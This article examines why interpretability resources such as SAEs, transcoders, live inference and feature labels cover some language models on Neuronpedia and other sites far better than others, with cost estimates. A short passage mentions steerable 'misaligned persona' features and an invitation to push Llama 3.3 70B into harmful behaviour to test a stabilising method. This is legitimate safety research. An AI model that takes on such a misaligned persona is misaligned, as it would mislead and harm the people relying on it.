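| Model | Parameters | Layers with SAEs or transcoders | Features in one set | Live inference | Steering | Graphs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | 124 million | 12 of 12 | 295,000 | Yes | – | No |
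| Qwen3.5 0.8B | 0.8 billion | 1 of 24 | 66,000 | – | – | No |
| Gemma 2 2B | 2.6 billion | 26 of 26 | 426,000 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Gemma 2 27B | 27 billion | 3 of 46 | 393,000 | – | – | No |
| Gemma 3 27B, chat version | 27 billion | 62 of 62 | 1 million | Yes | – | Yes |
| Gemma 4 31B | 31 billion | 1 of 60 | 131,000 | On request | No | No |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 70 billion | 1 of 80 | 66,000 | Yes | Yes | No |
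| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 280 billion | 0 of 43 | None | Yes | – | No |

Coverage is thinner towards the bottom of the table, but model size doesn't predict it well. Of the two models with 27 billion parameters, one has features on 3 layers and the other on 62. Qwen3.5 0.8B is small enough to run on an ordinary laptop, but it has an SAE on only one layer. The same is true of every other model in a list of 14 new SAEs that Lin and Chanin published in June 2026, which includes models with up to 32 billion parameters.

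Coverage also varies between versions of the same model, even though they cost the same to run. The base version of Gemma 2 9B has SAEs on all 42 layers, but the chat version has them only on layers 9, 20 and 31, according to Neuronpedia. For Llama 3.1 8B, OpenMOSS covered all 32 layers of the base version, while the researcher Andy Arditi covered seven layers of the chat version.

### Coverage depends on who trained the SAEs

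Neuronpedia can only host SAEs that somebody has trained. Google DeepMind trained them for three layers of Gemma 2 27B, and Neuronpedia has all three. Google DeepMind's *Announcing Gemma Scope 2* presented SAEs on every layer of Gemma 3 models, up to 27 billion parameters, as an improvement on the first release. Goodfire trained its SAEs on one layer each of Llama 3.3 70B (layer 50) and Llama 3.1 8B (layer 19), so it covered no more layers of the smaller model than of the larger one.

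Cost could still be the reason if it limits the people who train SAEs. The next table assumes 65,536 features per layer, 8 billion tokens of training text (as for many of Gemma's SAEs), 100 trillion operations a second and $2 per GPU-hour.

| | One middle layer | Every layer |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5 0.8B | 36 GPU-hours, $70 | 465 GPU-hours, $930 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 2,100 GPU-hours, $4,200 | 14,600 GPU-hours, $29,000 |

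Covering all 80 layers of Llama costs only about seven times as much as covering one, because one run of the model can supply activations for every layer. Storing those activations is harder, because at 16 bits per number they would take up 10.5 petabytes, which costs about $240,000 a month at S3's price. A team could avoid storing them by training all 80 SAEs while the model runs, but it would need many synchronized GPUs.

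Cost is a weaker explanation for why the smaller model, Qwen3.5 0.8B, has only one SAE. SAEs for all of its layers would cost less than a quarter as much as one for Llama, and Modal donated the computing for that one. One middle layer is probably enough for many purposes. Goodfire's *Mapping the Latent Space of Llama 3.3 70B* describes a feature map and a steering service built on a single intermediate layer. Attribution graphs are the main exception, since they need a transcoder on every layer.

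A lab's research priorities may affect what the public can explore more than its computing bill does. Google DeepMind said in the Gemma Scope 2 announcement that it had deprioritised fundamental research on tools like SAEs. Neuronpedia has large Google DeepMind collections for Gemma 2 and Gemma 3, but its Gemma 4 SAEs come from David Chanin and cover one layer per model. A bigger hosting budget wouldn't add SAEs for the other layers unless Neuronpedia spent some of it on training them.

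Components that need no training have much better coverage. Neuronpedia offers 5,120 attention heads for *Llama3.3-70B-IT*, 64 from each of the model's 80 layers. That is a small number of records, but in November 2026 Neuronpedia added 8.6 million neurons across nine models. It can evidently afford to host millions of records when the components are already part of the model.

The Jacobian Lens also becomes available for large models quickly because it is easy to prepare. The DeepSeek files on Hugging Face include a lens fitted on 25 prompts of at most 128 tokens each, so no more than 3,200 tokens in total. Even the smallest Gemma Scope SAEs were trained on over a million times as much text. Fitting the lens requires gradients, so each token takes more compute, and a lens fitted on so little text may be rough. In July 2026 Neuronpedia had fitted lenses for 36 models, up to Llama 3.3 70B,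 and asked contributors for lenses for larger models.

### Which models run live

Hosting costs should affect live inference the most, because each model needs its own server. Neuronpedia ran more than 20 models live in June 2026 and listed 43 in November, so perhaps half the models on the site had no server.

Some models without live servers would cost less to host than others that have them. On Neuronpedia's *Gemma-3-1B* page, from about the end of 2025, visitors had to request live inference for a base model whose weights take up 2 gigabytes. At late-2026 prices, a GPU for it would cost about $200 a month. The chat version of Gemma 3 27B needs far more memory, yet Neuronpedia's *Gemma-3-27B-IT* page offers both live search and new attribution graphs. Neuronpedia's *Gemma-4-31B* page also requires a request, and one 80-gigabyte A100 for that model would cost about $1,500 a month.

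Some SAEs lack live inference even though others for the same model have it. Visitors can search several sets of GPT-2 Small features with their own text, but Neuronpedia's *Sparse Autoencoder for GPT2-Small* page, which covers an OpenAI release from December 2023, has a notice to contact the team instead. GPU rent can't be the main obstacle, since a server for GPT-2 Small is already running. More likely, nobody has asked for that old release, or somebody would have to adapt the server's code to it.

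For Llama 3.1 8B, memory is a more plausible reason. The site offers live search for OpenMOSS's SAEs, which have about 32,000 features per layer, but not for EleutherAI's, which have 262,144. Each of EleutherAI's SAEs takes 4.3 gigabytes at 16 bits, more than a quarter the size of the model's weights.

Money seems to limit how many servers Neuronpedia has, but user demand helps determine which models get them. In 2025, Neuronpedia's *Llama 3.3 70B Instruct SAE* stated that live inference wasn't enabled. Neuronpedia enabled it that November "by popular demand", and in June 2026 it polled readers on which models to prioritise.

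A host can't meet demand for a model's attribution graphs unless someone has trained transcoders for that model. The documentation for circuit-tracer, *Attribution graphs and circuit tracing for language model interpretability*, lists transcoders for Qwen3 up to 14 billion parameters, gpt-oss-20b, and Gemma 3 up to 27 billion. It lists none for Llama 3.3 70B or DeepSeek-V4-Flash, so Neuronpedia couldn't trace either model with the listed transcoders, even if it rented more GPUs.

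### Which features visitors see

A publisher can also host a model and show only some of its features. In June 2024 OpenAI announced that it had found 16 million features in GPT-4 and released an online viewer. Simon Willison, a software developer who tried the viewer, quotes a note from the site in *8 posts tagged “interpretability”*. The note began "Only 65536 features available", which is 0.4% of the 16 million.

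OpenAI's note didn't explain the number. Storage is an unlikely reason. At Neuronpedia's average of 67 kilobytes per record, all 16 million features would fit in 1.1 terabytes and cost about $25 a month on S3. Finding good examples would have cost more, since many features would be rare and OpenAI would have had to run GPT-4 on a very large sample.

The note also said that the examples came from the uncopyrighted version of the Pile instead of OpenAI's internal training data. Willison points out that this version omits several parts of the original, including one collection of books and two of subtitles. A feature for film dialogue might therefore have poor examples. Copyright and secrecy affected which text visitors saw, even if they didn't affect the number of features.

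Anthropic published selected features of Claude 3 Sonnet in May 2024, some of them from an SAE with 34 million features. The public could try steering with only one, the Golden Gate Bridge feature. Anthropic had advertised that demonstration as available for a limited time, and Willison thought it had disappeared after about 24 hours. Anthropic was already running Sonnet for customers, so GPU costs may have had little to do with how briefly the demonstration ran.

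Some publishers leave features out because readers have limited time. In *GLUScope*, Gerstner and Schütze (2026) present a website for the neurons of OLMo-7B, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI. They recorded the strongest examples for every neuron on more than 20 million tokens, but made pages for only a few neurons, reasoning that nobody could look at them all. Anyone who can run the code can generate another page from the published data, without rerunning the model, and propose it for the site. This is a cheap way to let visitors choose which neurons to view.

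Before releasing Ember, Goodfire removed features associated with dangerous content, explicit material and malicious behaviour for safety reasons. A steering service might otherwise help people make a model produce harmful text. But the removed features were also some of the most useful for studying how models produce such text. Safety researchers could request access by email, and Goodfire considered each request, but researchers without an established reputation may have found it harder to get access.

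Neuronpedia is more permissive with some models. It lets visitors steer features of Llama 3.1 8B that Arditi and a colleague linked to a "misaligned persona". It also invites them to try to push Llama 3.3 70B into harmful behaviour, to test a method that keeps the model close to its usual character.

A feature can have a dashboard and still be hard to use if the dashboard has few or no examples. Neuronpedia took its examples for Llama 3.3 70B from 10,000 chat prompts of 128 tokens (1.3 million tokens in total), and those for the wide transcoders of Gemma 3 27B from 238,145 prompts of 512 tokens (122 million). A feature that is active once in a million tokens has a 28% chance of having no examples in the Llama sample, but would almost certainly have some in the Gemma sample.

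Using Neuronpedia's more common sample of 3.1 million tokens for Llama would have cost only about $10 more, at the disk speed and GPU prices assumed earlier. Matching the Gemma sample would have cost about $700. The team may have been rushing to meet the ICLR deadline.

Labels are expensive enough for cost to matter. If Gemma 3 27B has 262,144 transcoder features on each of its 62 layers, labelling them all would cost about $14,000 at one of EleutherAI's rates and $92,000 at another. One feature that Neuronpedia lists on layer 56 has no label, so a search of the labels can't find it. An early-layer feature from the same set has four labels, including "oakland" and "words starting with O", and Neuronpedia credits three of them to one visitor's requests. Two features are too few to represent the whole set, but visitors' interests do affect which labels exist.

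### Which models researchers study

Interpretability papers also concentrate on small models. *NNsight and NDIF* reports a survey of 184 papers that compares the largest open model in each by its score on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering 57 subjects, where guessing would score about 25%. In 60.6% of the papers published since February 2023, that model scored below 40%.

Fiotto-Kaufman, Loftus and their colleagues, who built NDIF, accept that researchers once had few capable open models. But the pattern continued after better ones appeared, so they suggest that engineering and computing were also obstacles. A lab with high-end GPUs can run models of up to 70 billion parameters. A model with 530 billion needs about a terabyte of GPU memory and has to run across several machines.

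That explanation is plausible, though its proponents run a service designed to remove those obstacles. The survey's papers came from an existing review, which may have over-represented certain topics. Papers also take months to write, so research normally lags somewhat behind new models. A small model can also be the better choice for a researcher who wants to examine every layer or repeat an experiment hundreds of times.

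Hosted SAEs probably didn't cause the concentration in the survey. Neuronpedia began hosting them in early 2024, after most of those papers were under way. At first it had SAEs only for GPT-2 Small, a choice that reflected researchers' existing use of the model. Neuronpedia's *GPT2-Small* lists six SAE releases, dated between December 2023 and July 2024.

Since then, hosting may have reinforced some choices. Neuronpedia's *Gemma-2-2B* page lists Google DeepMind's SAEs from July 2024 and three more releases from other researchers in 2025. Each release made the model more convenient for the next team, which could compare its results with existing features. In a project Neuronpedia featured in November 2025, Giuseppe Birardi used prompts about US capitals, the subject of the site's sample graph, to test a method for interpreting attribution graphs. The sample graph's Dallas example came from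 Anthropic's research, however, so Birardi might have chosen it without Neuronpedia.

Researchers also choose models for reasons other than cost. Gerstner and Schütze chose OLMo-7B because its training data is public, which is rare for open models. Their tool can't directly handle mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their parameters on each token, and that rules out DeepSeek's recent models. Neuronpedia can't run GPT-4 or Claude on any budget, because their weights are closed.

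The survey's 40% cutoff is now a weaker guide to model size. Gemma 2 2B, one of the smallest models on Neuronpedia, scores about 51%, so a paper on it would count as work on a more capable model. To measure the effect of hosting, someone could compare how often papers used Goodfire's SAE for Llama 3.3 70B before and after Neuronpedia began running it in November 2025. Goodfire had already released the weights in January, so any change would be easier to attribute to live access, although researchers would also have had newer models to study by then.

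### From CPUs to DeepSeek

In early 2024 Neuronpedia was still running GPT-2 Small on CPUs. Less than two years later it was running Llama 3.3 70B, which has over 500 times as many parameters.

The number of features grew too. Chanin and colleagues announced more than 64 million for Gemma 3, more than all of Neuronpedia had in March 2025. At the old average of 67 kilobytes each, they would take up 4.3 terabytes and add about $100 to the monthly S3 bill. Either the newer records are smaller or the "five+ terabytes" on Neuronpedia's home page is out of date.

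Lin's faster engine also let Neuronpedia raise its limits and host larger models, which weakens the case that cost determines what the public can explore. But better software can't explain all of the growth, so Neuronpedia must also have found more money or donated computing. The weights of DeepSeek-V4-Flash are a mixture of 8-bit and 4-bit numbers and take up between 140 and 280 gigabytes. The cheapest single card on the earlier price list that could hold them costs about $6,600 a month, more than Lin's highest estimate for all of Neuronpedia's servers and databases in 2024.

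DeepSeek's design makes it cheaper to run than its size suggests. According to *DeepSeek-V4-Flash (EasyDeL)*, a converted copy of the model, each layer has 256 specialised blocks called experts and uses six of them per token, plus one that is always on. The experts used on a token have about 7.6 billion parameters in total. Even if the rest of the model brought that to twice as many, running it on 8 billion tokens would take about 680 GPU-hours, a third of the time needed to reach layer 50 of Llama 3.3 70B. With software that could capture activations at full speed, someone could therefore train the first SAE for Neuronpedia's largest model for less than Goodfire's SAE is estimated to have cost.
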